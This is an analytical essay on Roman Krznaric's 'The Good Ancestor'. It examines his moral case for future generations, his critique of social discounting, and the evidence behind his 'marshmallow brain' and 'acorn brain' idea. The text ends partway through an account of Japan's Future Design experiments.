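# Roman Krznaric's "The Good Ancestor": the acorn brain, long-term thinking and longtermism

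## What the book argues and where it came from

Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor: How to Think Long Term in a Short-Term World*, published in Britain on 16 July 2020, is a work of popular philosophy about how people and governments could take more account of those who will live long after them. Krznaric, a social philosopher born in Sydney in 1970, taught politics at British universities before he turned to writing full time. His earlier books include *Empathy*, on understanding other people's lives, and he founded a travelling Empathy Museum. He is also a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking and is building a clock to keep time for 10,000 years. The foundation introduced his October 2020 talk there, *Becoming a Better Ancestor*, by noting his special interest in extending empathy to future generations.

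The title comes from Jonas Salk, who led the team behind the first successful polio vaccine and asked in a 1977 speech, "Are we being good ancestors?" Krznaric told Sarah Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that he came across the question through the Long Now Foundation. It helped him focus an older frustration. He told the journalist Huw Morris that for years he had read complaints about short-termism and calls for more long-term thinking, but hardly anyone said what long-term thinking was. In the Long Now Foundation's *Six ways to think long term*, his summary of the book, he sets the minimum for long-term thinking at a hundred years, because that takes a person past their own death and into a future they can affect but won't see.

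The book has twelve chapters in three parts. Part one sets out the question and describes a human mind pulled between short-term and long-term thinking. Only the second chapter is about the brain. Part two gives six ways of thinking long term. Part three covers what Krznaric calls the time rebellion, which consists of proposals for changing democracy, the economy and culture.

Readers often meet the book alongside writing about future people from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. Longtermism, a view that grew out of that movement, holds that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. (Krznaric sometimes writes "long-termism", with a hyphen, to mean long-term thinking in general, which doesn't require a particular moral theory.) Longtermists worry most about existential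 risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, on existential risk, in March 2020, four months before Krznaric's book. *The Good Ancestor* draws on Ord's work and cites his one-in-six estimate of the danger to humanity over the next century. William MacAskill, also at Oxford, didn't publish *What We Owe the Future* until August 2022, so Krznaric's book is not a reply to it.

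### The moral case

Krznaric starts from politics. In *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?* (2020), an essay published the same month as the book, he recalls studying democracy for nearly a decade without noticing that it excludes everyone not yet born. Future people can't vote, and they can't buy anything, so no company loses their business by harming them. He compares their position to that of slaves and of women before they won political rights.

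The comparison fits how future people are excluded, but not how that could be remedied. Women could campaign for the vote and a parliament could grant it, but someone who will be born in 2150 can't campaign or vote today. Krznaric acknowledged this in an interview with the podcaster Luke Robert Mason, *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, saying that future people cannot throw themselves in front of the King's horse as a suffragette did. He can ask instead for proxies, living people whose job is to speak for later ones.

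Krznaric calls the attitude behind the exclusion *tempus nullius*, Latin for "nobody's time". He models the term on *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the legal doctrine under which Britain colonised Australia as if no indigenous people lived there. He argues that rich societies now treat the future in the same way, as an empty territory where they can dump ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste. This description of their behaviour is vivid and often fair, but the argument needs a further step. *Terra nullius* was false when the colonists relied on it because people were living in Australia, whereas future people do not exist yet. Krznaric has to show that they have claims on people alive now.

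Krznaric borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to imagine shooting an arrow into a distant wood and wounding someone there. The shot isn't excused by the victim's distance or by the archer not knowing who the victim is, and Parfit held that distance in time is no better an excuse than distance in space. Krznaric adds that planting a bomb on a train that will hurt a child is equally wrong whether it goes off now, in ten minutes or in ten years. His real-world example is high-level nuclear waste, which can harm people centuries from now.

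From there Krznaric reaches his main ethical principle, a Golden Rule between generations that he calls the Baton: "do unto future generations as you would have past generations do unto you". People alive today may wish their ancestors had not passed on colonial racism or an economy that runs on fossil fuels, so they should not pass on comparable harms. The rule also means leaving future generations things that will benefit them. Krznaric illustrates this with a story from the Talmud about a man planting a carob tree that won't bear fruit in his lifetime, who explains that his ancestors planted for him.

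Parfit's book also contains the best-known difficulty for this kind of rule, the non-identity problem. Large social choices change who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. Hardly anyone now living would exist if Britain had never industrialised, so it is hard to say that the Victorians made people alive today worse off by burning coal. Parfit still thought it matters whether the people who come later live well or badly, whoever they turn out to be. Krznaric's rule can withstand the problem if it means this. It is harder to defend as a promise to particular descendants, which is how the language of ancestors and batons tends to make it sound.

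Krznaric writes in his essay that some 150 million children are at risk of dying from causes related to malnutrition, and he asks whether they have a stronger claim than future generations. He answers that the two causes overlap, because today's children are part of the future and a cleaner atmosphere helps both them and their successors. That is true of schools and clean air, but it is less help to a finance minister choosing between food aid this year and a waste store built to last ten thousand years.

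### Nearly seven trillion people

Krznaric has one more argument, the Scales, and it is about numbers. Put everyone alive today on one side of a balance and everyone yet to be born on the other. About 100 billion people have been born and have died over the past 50,000 years, and 7.7 billion were alive when he wrote. Over the next 50,000 years nearly 7 trillion more will be born. He credits the calculation to the writer Richard Fisher, and it is a single multiplication:

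135 million births a year × 50,000 years = 6.75 trillion births

The same multiplication over a thousand years gives 135 billion, the other figure Krznaric uses. On these numbers, there will be nearly 880 future people for each person alive today.

The figure of 6.75 trillion assumes that births stay at 135 million a year for 50,000 years. Krznaric states the condition (no mass extinction, no dramatic fall in the birth rate), but it is a much bigger assumption than it looks. If births fell by 1% a year indefinitely, about 13.5 billion more people would ever be born, less than twice the population of 2020. Nobody can forecast births over fifty millennia, so the figure is best taken as an illustration of how long the future might be.

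The moral point needs far less than that. At 135 million births a year, as many people will be born within 57 years as are alive today. Krznaric asks how anyone could *ignore* the wellbeing of so many people, which is a modest demand. He doesn't ask readers to add up all that wellbeing and let the total set today's priorities, which would be a far more radical step.

### The attack on discounting

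Krznaric detests social discounting, the practice in government cost-benefit analysis of giving later costs and benefits less weight. He calls it "a weapon of intergenerational oppression disguised as a rational economic methodology", in a line from the book that Michael Pawlyn quotes in his review for the RIBA Journal, an architects' magazine.

He describes the mechanism to Mason as something like compound interest in reverse. At a rate of 3.5%, an analyst divides a benefit by 1.035 for every year of delay. A benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years therefore counts as 100 ÷ 1.035⁵⁰, or about 18. If it arrives in 100 years it counts as about 3. Small changes in the rate matter a great deal over such periods:

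| Annual rate | 100 after 50 years counts as | 100 after 100 years counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78 | 61 |
| 1.5% | 48 | 23 |
| 3.0% | 23 | 5 |
| 3.5% | 18 | 3 |

The 3.5% was Britain's headline rate when Krznaric wrote. He overstates its effect when he says that benefits beyond about 50 years become negligible, because a benefit counted at 18 out of 100 can still change a decision. The British rate also fell for distant years. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), analysts used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that, so a benefit of 100 counted as about 20 after 50 years and about 5 after a century. Krznaric's complaint is close to right for projects whose benefits are a hundred years away.

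Whether the markdown is unjust depends on the reasons for it, and the Treasury's guidance gives these as a sum:

rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

δ is pure time preference, or impatience, and L allows for unpredictable disasters. The last term, μg, is the wealth effect, the basis of economists' main reply to Krznaric. g is expected growth in consumption per head, and μ is how fast an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. With μ at 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much good from the pound. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich, so a pound saved for them does roughly a seventh of the good it would do today. Taking money from people today to give to them would mean taking from the poorer generation.

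Krznaric appeals to Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose work lies behind this formula. In 1928 Ramsey called discounting the welfare of later generations "ethically indefensible". But his objection applies only to δ, because the wealth effect discounts later money, which is expected to buy less welfare. Discounting at δ alone would reduce a benefit of 100 a century away to 61. The Treasury had partly accepted Ramsey's argument: for projects running past 50 years, its guidance told analysts to repeat the calculation without δ. That raises the weight on a benefit a century away from about 5 out of 100 to about 8, so most of the discount comes from something other than impatience.

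Krznaric's better answer, which he gave Mason, addresses the wealth effect itself. He could not see how "any amount of money in your pocket" would reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Growth can't replace an ice sheet because it makes people richer only in things that an economy can produce.

Economists have a way of dealing with this without changing the discount rate. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, whom the Treasury commissioned to review its method, explain it in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). As ecosystems grow scarcer, the analyst raises the price put on them and then discounts as usual. If the value of a wetland rises by 2% a year relative to other goods, the rise cancels out the wealth effect in the discount rate. A benefit worth 100 at today's prices will then be worth 269 in 50 years, and at 3.5% that counts as 48 today instead of 18.

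This only works where someone can put a sensible price on the loss. For an ice sheet whose melting raises the sea for thousands of years, the price is a guess, and the result depends on it. Freeman and Groom themselves advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on a standard rate for the largest and longest projects, and to analyse their effects on welfare directly. The economists' reply is also weak because g is a forecast. If ecological damage made later generations poorer than this one, μg would turn negative and the same formula would give their losses more weight. The Greenland remark is therefore a good objection to assuming that growth will make up for every loss, but Krznaric is wrong to treat it as a refutation of discounting.

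The British government has since moved slightly closer to his position. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had cut the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in his autumn Budget. At a constant 3%, a benefit of 100 in 50 years' time counts as 23 today.

Krznaric would replace discounting with a principle drawn from ecology. Species last by looking after the place that will look after their offspring, so he argues that the present generation should live within the Earth's limits and hand on a habitable world. This principle sets a minimum for what later people receive, but it does not determine how much to spend on them beyond that, which is the question economists invented discounting to answer.

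### Clocks, phones and elections

When Mason asked why people have such a poor relationship with the future, Krznaric first pointed to the brain, part of which chases quick rewards (the marshmallow brain) while another part plans (the acorn brain). He added that this was "not the whole answer by any means". In *Six ways to think long term* he lists six drivers of short-termism, all of them features of society.

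The oldest cause of short-term thinking that Krznaric identifies is the clock. Mechanical clocks in the fourteenth century chimed perhaps once an hour, but most had minute hands by 1700 and second hands were standard by 1800. Factory owners used them to regiment work. Phones have since added constant distraction. Financial markets reward speculation, with a history of booms and busts that Krznaric traces from the Dutch tulip bubble of 1637 to the crash of 2008. Politicians struggle to see past the next election. Krznaric also blames the uncertainty of a tightly connected world, where shocks spread quickly and make even the near future hard to predict. He thinks the pursuit of endless economic growth underlies all of these causes, and compares it to a child blowing up a balloon with no idea that it could burst.

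The list is plausible, but Krznaric supports it with history and anecdote, and some of his own examples weaken it. He admires London's sewers as a feat of long-range planning, but the city built them after the Great Stink of 1858, when second hands had been standard for half a century and speculation was more than two hundred years old. He also told Darmody that geologists were discovering the great age of the Earth just as industrial time was speeding up. Evidently a society can live by the clock and still plan generations ahead. We can't tell from the list which of the six drivers contributes most to short-term thinking, or whether people's horizons have shrunk since 1700.

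Krznaric still needs the cultural half of his argument. He dates the reward-seeking part of the brain to 80 million years ago and says that humans share it with rats. The people who began the medieval cathedrals already had it, so it can't explain why their descendants would plan less far ahead than they did.

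## The marshmallow brain and the acorn brain: the claim and the evidence

Krznaric turns to the brain to show that humans are capable of long-term thinking. *How Humans Grew Acorn Brains*, an essay that draws on the book, contrasts the 80-million-year-old marshmallow brain with an acorn brain that is "a mere two million years old". He places the acorn brain in the frontal lobe, especially in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the lobe, and says it enables us to plan over long periods. As evidence that other animals lack this ability, he says that a chimpanzee will strip the leaves off a branch to fish for termites but will never make a dozen such tools and put them aside for next week.

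The essay gives four explanations of how the capacity evolved. One is wayfinding. People who hunted and foraged over long distances needed mental maps, and plotting a route also means thinking ahead in time. Another is the grandmother effect. Women who lived long past childbearing helped their grandchildren survive, and Krznaric argues that living among several generations of kin lengthened our ancestors' time horizons. The other two are social cooperation, which depends on expecting favours to be returned, and toolmaking, which takes a series of steps towards a goal.

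There is decent evidence that the grandmother effect helps explain why women live so long. *Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Women* (Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2004) found that in Finnish and Canadian families from before modern medicine, a woman had about two extra grandchildren for every decade she lived beyond 50. The effect is a much weaker explanation of planning, since killer whales also have helpful grandmothers and nobody credits them with long-term planning. All four explanations concern kin, partners who can return a favour, or the planner's own next meal, so none gives much reason to expect concern for strangers in 2150.

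Krznaric calls the human ability to think long term "unrivaled", yet he told Mason that the marshmallow brain is the more dominant. Both can be true, since humans could plan better than any other animal and still not plan very much. In the Irish Times interview *Your ‘marshmallow brain’ vs your ‘acorn brain’*, he attributes the imbalance partly to habit. He says people are more used to using their short-term brains, and that apps and electoral cycles make this worse. This explanation is easier to defend because habits can change, and it leaves less of the imbalance for anatomy to explain.

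### The marshmallow test

The marshmallow brain takes its name from experiments that the psychologist Walter Mischel began at Stanford University's nursery school in the 1960s. A child could have a small treat at once or a better one by waiting alone until the experimenter came back, usually after 15 minutes. Krznaric writes that "the majority failed". In a video talk, *Retrain your brain for long-term thinking*, he adds that this gave people the idea that humans are wired for short-termism.

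His statement matches the popular account. Jonah Lehrer's *Don't!*, a 2009 New Yorker article that did much to make the test famous, put the share of children who held out at about 30%. But Mischel varied the conditions between groups to find out what makes waiting hard, not to measure how impatient children are, and the results varied enormously. In *Attention in Delay of Gratification* (1970), Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen tested 32 children with cookies and pretzels. Children who had both treats in front of them waited about one minute on average, compared with about 11 minutes when both were out of sight. An overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many children had the food in front of them.

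It also depends on whether the child believes the adult. Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin (2013), in *Rational Snacking*, gave 28 children an art project before the marshmallow. An experimenter promised each child better crayons and stickers. For half the children she came back with them, and for the other half she came back with an apology. The children then took the usual 15-minute test with the same experimenter:

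| Experience with the adult | Average wait | Waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| She kept her promises | 12 min 2 s | 9 of 14 |
| She broke her promises | 3 min 2 s | 1 of 14 |

The study is small, but the difference is very large, and the experimenters produced it in a few minutes. A child who has just watched an adult break two promises has good reason to eat the marshmallow. She may be thinking about the future well and predicting that the second marshmallow won't arrive.

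Krznaric raises this objection himself. He writes in his essay that children from wealthier homes find it easier to resist the treat, and that distrust and fear of scarcity can push a child towards eating it. He then turns to what he considers a more fundamental criticism, that people also have an acorn brain. He should have examined the first objection further. If trust can get most of a group to wait when they would otherwise have eaten the treat, the test is poor evidence for a brain system that dominates behaviour.

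Larger studies have mostly examined a different claim, that waiting at four predicts success later in life. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) used data on 918 American children who took a seven-minute version of the test at about four and a half. It concentrated on 552 whose mothers had no college degree, because Mischel's follow-ups had drawn on families around Stanford. Each extra minute of waiting was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. The correlation was half the size that Mischel's team had reported, and it shrank by two-thirds after controlling for family background, early ability and the home environment. Most of the remaining difference was between children who could wait at least 20 seconds and those who could not.

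In *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes* (2024), Jessica Sperber and colleagues followed 702 people from the same study to age 26. Waiting longer correlated with more years of education (0.17) and a lower body mass index (−0.17). Each correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation between people (0.17² ≈ 0.03). Almost none of the links between waiting and adult outcomes remained statistically significant after controls.

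These results weaken Krznaric's argument less than they weaken the self-help books, because he never says that the test predicts who will get rich. But the 2018 study does matter to his argument, because most of the children in its much larger sample, about 55%, waited the full seven minutes. The share was 68% among children whose mothers had degrees and 45% among the rest. Waiting seven minutes is easier than waiting fifteen, and we can't tell how many would have lasted that long.

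Results from the marshmallow test are also awkward for Krznaric's view that clocks, phones and markets have shortened people's horizons. *Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification* (Carlson et al., 2018) compared American children who took the test in different decades. Those tested in the 2000s waited about two minutes longer, over a ten-minute period, than those tested in the 1960s. Most of the adults the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. The test provides little evidence about climate policy, but if Krznaric uses it as evidence of human short-termism, he has to accept that the trend in its results goes against his view.

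### Two brains or one

In his video, Krznaric describes "a struggle" between the marshmallow and the acorn. Neuroscientists once had a respectable theory of this kind about delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes.

In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (2004), Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 students while they chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one up to six weeks later. When the smaller sum was available that day, activity rose in areas connected with the midbrain dopamine system, including the ventral striatum. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. When these areas were relatively more active than the dopamine-linked ones, students tended to choose the later reward. The dopamine-linked and cortical areas clearly resemble Krznaric's marshmallow and acorn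 brains, respectively.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) designed a sharper test in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. Ten people chose between a fixed $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months. McClure's team had linked the ventral striatum and related areas to impatience. If these areas responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should have stayed much the same when the later offer improved. Instead it rose and fell with how much each person valued the later offer, judging by that person's choices, even when the reward was months away.

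A single scale of value can also produce the feeling of a struggle. Psychologists often describe delay discounting with this formula:

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is what the reward is worth to them now. Someone with a k of 0.05 a day who is offered $20 today or $30 in 20 days values the $30 at 30 ÷ 2 = $15 and takes the $20. If both options are pushed back by 60 days, the $20 is worth 20 ÷ 4 = $5 and the $30 is worth 30 ÷ 5 = $6, so they plan to wait. Sixty days later, when the $20 is available immediately, they change their mind. The same formula accounts for both the plan to wait and the change of mind, without assuming that one brain overrules another.

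The prefrontal cortex still matters. In *Lateral Prefrontal Cortex and Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice*, Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to disrupt it briefly. People chose immediate rewards more often when the left side was disrupted, but not when the right side was. The pulses did not change how attractive people rated the rewards, and made no difference to their choices when both options lay in the future. This is the best support for Krznaric's anatomical claim, because it is evidence that the region affects choices and not just that it is active on a scan. But the region seems to help people act on a preference they already have when something tempting is available now, which is a narrower role than long-term thinking as a whole.

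Imagining the future depends heavily on another part of the brain, the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. In *Patients with Hippocampal Amnesia Cannot Imagine New Experiences*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked five people with hippocampal damage to picture scenes such as lying on a beach. Four could produce only disconnected fragments. If the acorn brain includes the ability to picture a world one hasn't seen, a good part of it depends on a structure that rats also have.

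This undermines the dates as well. The ancestors of humans and rats split roughly 80 million years ago, but dopamine-based reward circuits also exist in lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours some 500 million years ago. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is far older than two million years. Macaque monkeys have one, and their last common ancestor with humans lived about 25 million years ago. In the past two million years, the human brain got much bigger. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex in Humans Relative to Nonhuman Primates*, estimated that the prefrontal share of the cortex is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. That is a real difference, but it is a difference in the size of a region that chimpanzees also have.

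In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen (2020) explain that the same basic brain regions occur across the vertebrates, and that evolution has modified them in every lineage, including the supposedly primitive parts. Many psychologists have made the underlying mistake of picturing evolution as laying new, rational structures on top of old, impulsive ones. Cesario and his colleagues also object to treating the choice to wait as human and the choice to grab as animal, since whether waiting is wise depends on the circumstances, as Kidd's experiment with children illustrates.

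Even the brain's reward system is involved in predicting the future. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) described how dopamine neurons in monkeys at first respond to a drop of juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the neurons respond to the light instead, and their activity dips if the juice fails to arrive. Their activity reflects the difference between the reward the monkey expected and the reward it got. Krznaric's "dopamine hits" from social media are a reasonable shorthand for a habit, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the reward system responds only to the present.

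### Animals that save their tools

Evidence also counts against Krznaric's chimpanzee example. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose from a set of useful and useless tools, and sent it to a waiting room. Apes often took a suitable tool with them and brought it back an hour later. One orangutan and one bonobo did so after a 14-hour delay that included a night's sleep.

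Ravens have done something similar. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath trained five birds to open a puzzle box with a stone. The researchers then took the box away and offered the stone among other objects. The ravens usually picked the stone and used it when the box came back, even after 17 hours.

The closest counterexample to Krznaric's claim about the dozen tools is a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo. Osvath's *Spontaneous Planning for Future Stone Throwing by a Male Chimpanzee* (2009) reports that the animal collected stones before visitors arrived and left them in piles facing the public side of his enclosure. He also knocked off pieces of concrete to use as more stones. Hours later he threw them at people. Krznaric's "never" is therefore too strong, although the evidence comes from one animal who planned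 for later the same day, not the next week.

In *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf (2017) raised a serious objection. The ravens had already learned that the stone brought food, so they could have chosen it because of past rewards, without imagining the future. Behaviour that brings a benefit much later needn't involve foresight. A young squirrel, for example, buries acorns before it has lived through a winter.

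Prospection, the ability to imagine and evaluate possible futures, may set humans apart. *The evolution of foresight*, a 2007 review by Suddendorf and Corballis, distinguishes memory systems by how flexibly they let an animal prepare for the future. They consider episodic memory, the memory of particular events, the most flexible, because people can rearrange its contents into events that have never happened. They found no convincing evidence of this in other animals, and later studies of ravens and the stone-thrower haven't settled the matter.

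Krznaric can safely say that humans plan much further ahead, and for many more things, than any other known animal. He doesn't need the claim that other animals cannot save a tool for later, which the experiments contradict.

### Imagining, waiting and caring

The bigger problem with the acorn brain is that it combines three different things: imagining the future, waiting for a reward of one's own, and caring what happens to people one will never meet. The book's argument depends most on the third.

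Krznaric credits the acorn brain with pension saving, song lists for funerals, the Great Wall of China and planting an acorn for posterity. Saving for a pension requires picturing old age and giving up money now, but the saver gets the money back. Choosing funeral songs requires imagining a time after one's own death, but no sacrifice. The emperors who built the Great Wall planned on an enormous scale, but they used conscripted labour and were defending territory they already held. Only planting the acorn clearly requires generosity towards strangers, and Krznaric's example of that, *The Man Who Planted Trees*, is fiction.

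A person who cannot imagine their own future can still be willing to wait for a reward. Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012), in *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, tested a man who could not picture events in his own future because of amnesia. He discounted the value of delayed money at a normal rate. He could evidently know that $100 next month was worth waiting for without being able to picture himself spending it.

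The most useful evidence on concern for later people comes from a game in Oliver Hauser and colleagues' *Cooperating with the Future* (2014). Groups of five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise the next group got nothing. Players could not benefit from restraint, so the game separates concern for successors from patience about one's own reward.

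Most players took a sustainable share. The pool nearly always collapsed anyway, because a minority took far more. When the players voted and everyone had to take the median amount, the pool usually survived. All the players understood what their choices would do to the next group, so the greedy minority can't have been short of foresight. They were short of concern, or at least of enough concern to give up the money. The result is encouraging about most people and discouraging about leaving the matter to individuals, which is a more useful finding for Krznaric than anything in the brain scans. (The stakes were small and the next "generation" was another set of players, so it would be rash to read off from it how much people would give up for the year 2150.)

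The timescales are another reason for caution. The marshmallow test lasts 15 minutes at most, and the scanner studies covered delays of up to six months. Krznaric's minimum for long-term thinking is a hundred years, and he notes that for most people "the future goes dark after 15 to 20 years". Evidence about how people wait for their own money may not apply to a future they won't live to see.

Krznaric knows that planning ability and good intentions are different things. He told Mason that Gus Levy, a former head of Goldman Sachs, had described his firm as greedy but "long-term greedy", and he called this a very narrow kind of long-term thinking. He is right, but it still takes the planning ability that he attributes to the acorn brain. Training people to plan further ahead could help them care for future generations or pursue profit more patiently. Persuading them to use that ability for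 future generations takes a moral argument, which the brain can't supply.

### A story about human nature

Krznaric has a better defence of the acorn brain than the neuroscience. He told Mason that changing a society means changing its stories, including the one in which people are "short-term marshmallow brain thinkers". Once people tell a new story about human nature, he said, they can build new institutions on it. On this reading, the idea of the acorn brain is meant to stop people giving up on long-term planning. The belief that humans are hopelessly impulsive is false whatever researchers find about the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and someone who holds it has little reason to support a hundred-year flood plan.

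There is some evidence that such stories affect behaviour. In *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, Sabine Doebel and Yuko Munakata (2018) put preschool children into groups and told some of them that their own group had waited for two marshmallows while the other group hadn't. These children waited longer than children who were told the reverse. This supports the mechanism Krznaric proposes, that beliefs about people like ourselves change what we do. But the children were waiting only a few minutes for their own treat, so the study doesn't show that a story could make voters accept higher taxes for people not yet born.

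The defence would be stronger if he presented the pair only as a story. But in his essay he calls it a "scientific truth" that people are "wired for long-term thinking", and much of the pair's authority with readers comes from the dates and the name of the brain region. Readers who learn that the dates are wrong may reject the hopeful part too. He could drop the anatomy without losing much and say that people can imagine distant futures, that they often wait when they have reason to trust the promise, and that most of them will leave something for strangers if the rules stop a few from taking everything.

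## From capacity to practice: six ways of thinking and the institutions meant to support them

People can imagine the distant future without planning for it, so Krznaric spends the middle of his book on habits of thought and the last part on institutions. He pairs each of his six ways to think long term with one of six drivers of short-termism, and Logan (2022), in *Book review*, lists the pairs. Some fit better than others. Forecasting is an obvious response to an uncertain world, but it is hard to see how wanting posterity's good opinion would make people less distracted by their phones.

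Deep-time humility means seeing human history against the age of the Earth. It helps most with slow processes such as the carbon cycle. A power station that runs for forty years leaves carbon dioxide in the air for centuries, and a planner who considers only the forty years will misjudge its effects. But people can't work out what to do from a sense of scale alone, and a reader could equally conclude that nothing our species does matters much. Krznaric acknowledged the idea's limited influence when he told Mason that two hundred years of art about deep time had failed to defeat the factory clock or the iPhone.

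A legacy mindset starts from the wish to be remembered well. Krznaric wants people to extend that wish from their own families to strangers in the future. One of his examples is Wangari Maathai, who founded the Green Belt Movement in Kenya. By her death in 2011 it had trained more than 25,000 women in forestry and planted 40 million trees. The motive appeals to people who share none of Krznaric's politics, including wealthy investors who disagree with him about capitalism. He admits that donors can also satisfy it by having a gallery wing named after them.

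Intergenerational justice replaces that wish with a duty. It includes Krznaric's Golden Rule between generations and the seventh-generation principle, the practice among some Native American peoples of weighing how a decision will affect people seven generations ahead. A council that followed this principle would have to consider the people who would later need an aquifer's water before pumping it dry. Krznaric puts seven generations at 150 to 200 years, but he asked a group of British MPs to try thinking 30 to 50 years ahead. That may be realistic, but it is at most half his own minimum for long-term thinking.

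Cathedral thinking means starting projects that other people will finish after one's own lifetime. Krznaric illustrates its usefulness with the London sewer system, which the engineer Joseph Bazalgette planned to last at least a century and which Londoners still use. The sewers don't strictly fit the definition, because Bazalgette completed the main system in the 1870s and lived until 1891. It is much easier to ask a government for a project like this, which helps the present generation as well as later ones. Parliament wasn't especially far-sighted. Cholera had killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849, but MPs passed the necessary law only when the stench of the Thames, known as the Great Stink, reached Parliament.

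In holistic forecasting, planners prepare for several futures instead of just one. The oil company Shell did this in the early 1970s, when its planners imagined a sharp rise in the oil price before the shock of 1973. Krznaric's own version is less open. He describes three paths for civilisation, Breakdown, Reform and Transformation, and defines Reform as an inadequate response that only postpones collapse. Because he puts "green growth" under Reform, his scheme excludes the possibility that green growth works. He also appeals to the S-curve, in which growth speeds up, slows and then levels off. Levelling off is not collapse, so he needs separate evidence that a collapse would follow.

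### Which long-term projects deserve support

The sixth way is a transcendent goal, which Krznaric needs because the other five can serve terrible ends. He told Mason, "I don't think there's anything necessarily inherently good about long-termism." Hitler, for example, hoped to found a Thousand-Year Reich, and North Korea's ruling family has passed power down through three generations.

Krznaric proposes the goal of one-planet thriving, which means meeting present and future needs within the Earth's ecological limits. In the Long Now Foundation summary, he takes two rules from the ecological economist Herman Daly: people should use resources no faster than the Earth can regenerate them, and create no more waste than it can absorb. He uses the goal to decide which long-term projects to support, so he would back a seed vault but not a fifty-year plan for new coal mines. He argues that settling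 Mars can wait, just as a mountaineer gets base camp in order before trying for the summit.

The ecological rules alone would not exclude North Korea, where poverty keeps resource use per person low. Krznaric needs the word "thriving" to exclude it, and doughnut economics partly defines that word. The economist Kate Raworth, who is his wife, pictures a good economy as a ring. The inner edge is a social foundation, a minimum of food, health care, housing, political voice and other needs. The outer edge is an ecological ceiling, beyond which people damage the climate and the other systems they depend on. A society should meet everyone's needs without crossing the ceiling, so a dynasty that starves and silences its people fails the test even if it emits little carbon.

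The combined test is much better at rejecting projects than at choosing between those that remain. A government couldn't use it to decide whether to build a dam that will replace a coal plant and flood a village. The test also leaves more room for economic growth than Krznaric suggests. He cites an estimate that humanity uses the equivalent of 1.6 Earths a year, but about 60% of that footprint is the area of forest needed to absorb our carbon dioxide. If we eliminated those emissions and changed nothing else, the figure would fall to about 0.64. (The doughnut's ceiling is stricter, since it also covers problems such as nitrogen pollution.) The figure of 1.6 Earths therefore doesn't establish that growth has to end, though Krznaric may be right that it does.

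### Speaking for the people of 2060

The best experimental evidence for any of Krznaric's institutional proposals comes from Future Design, a Japanese method in which people discuss a decision as if they belonged to a later generation. Its founder, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, describes its origin on a page of Kyoto University of Advanced Science's Future Design Research Center. At a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012, someone objected that his work on social dilemmas left out future people. Saijo suggested creating an imaginary future generation to negotiate with the present one, and another guest told him that the Iroquois already thought seven generations ahead. Krznaric says this seventh-generation principle directly inspired the method, but by Saijo's account he had the idea before he learned of the principle.

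Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, describes how the town of Yahaba used the method in 2015, after the national government asked local authorities for a vision of 2060. Over six months, some residents discussed the future as themselves. Others put on traditional festival coats and imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The first group talked about present-day worries such as a shortage of nursing homes. The second proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, an author who had climbed it. The same citizens later discussed the water supply and proposed raising water rates, which the town did. According to Osaka University, Yahaba also used the method for its main administrative plan in 2019.

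The water rates are the most impressive part of the story because the residents were proposing to charge themselves. But without a similar town that held ordinary meetings, we can't tell how much the role-play contributed.

Saijo's team had tested the idea in a controlled experiment with 180 students. Each "generation" of three people had ten minutes to choose between two options. For the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced each payoff by 900 yen for the next generation, while choosing B left them unchanged. Each generation earned more by choosing A, but four in a row that chose A would earn 9,000 yen in total (3,600 + 2,700 + 1,800 + 900), while four that chose B would earn 10,800.

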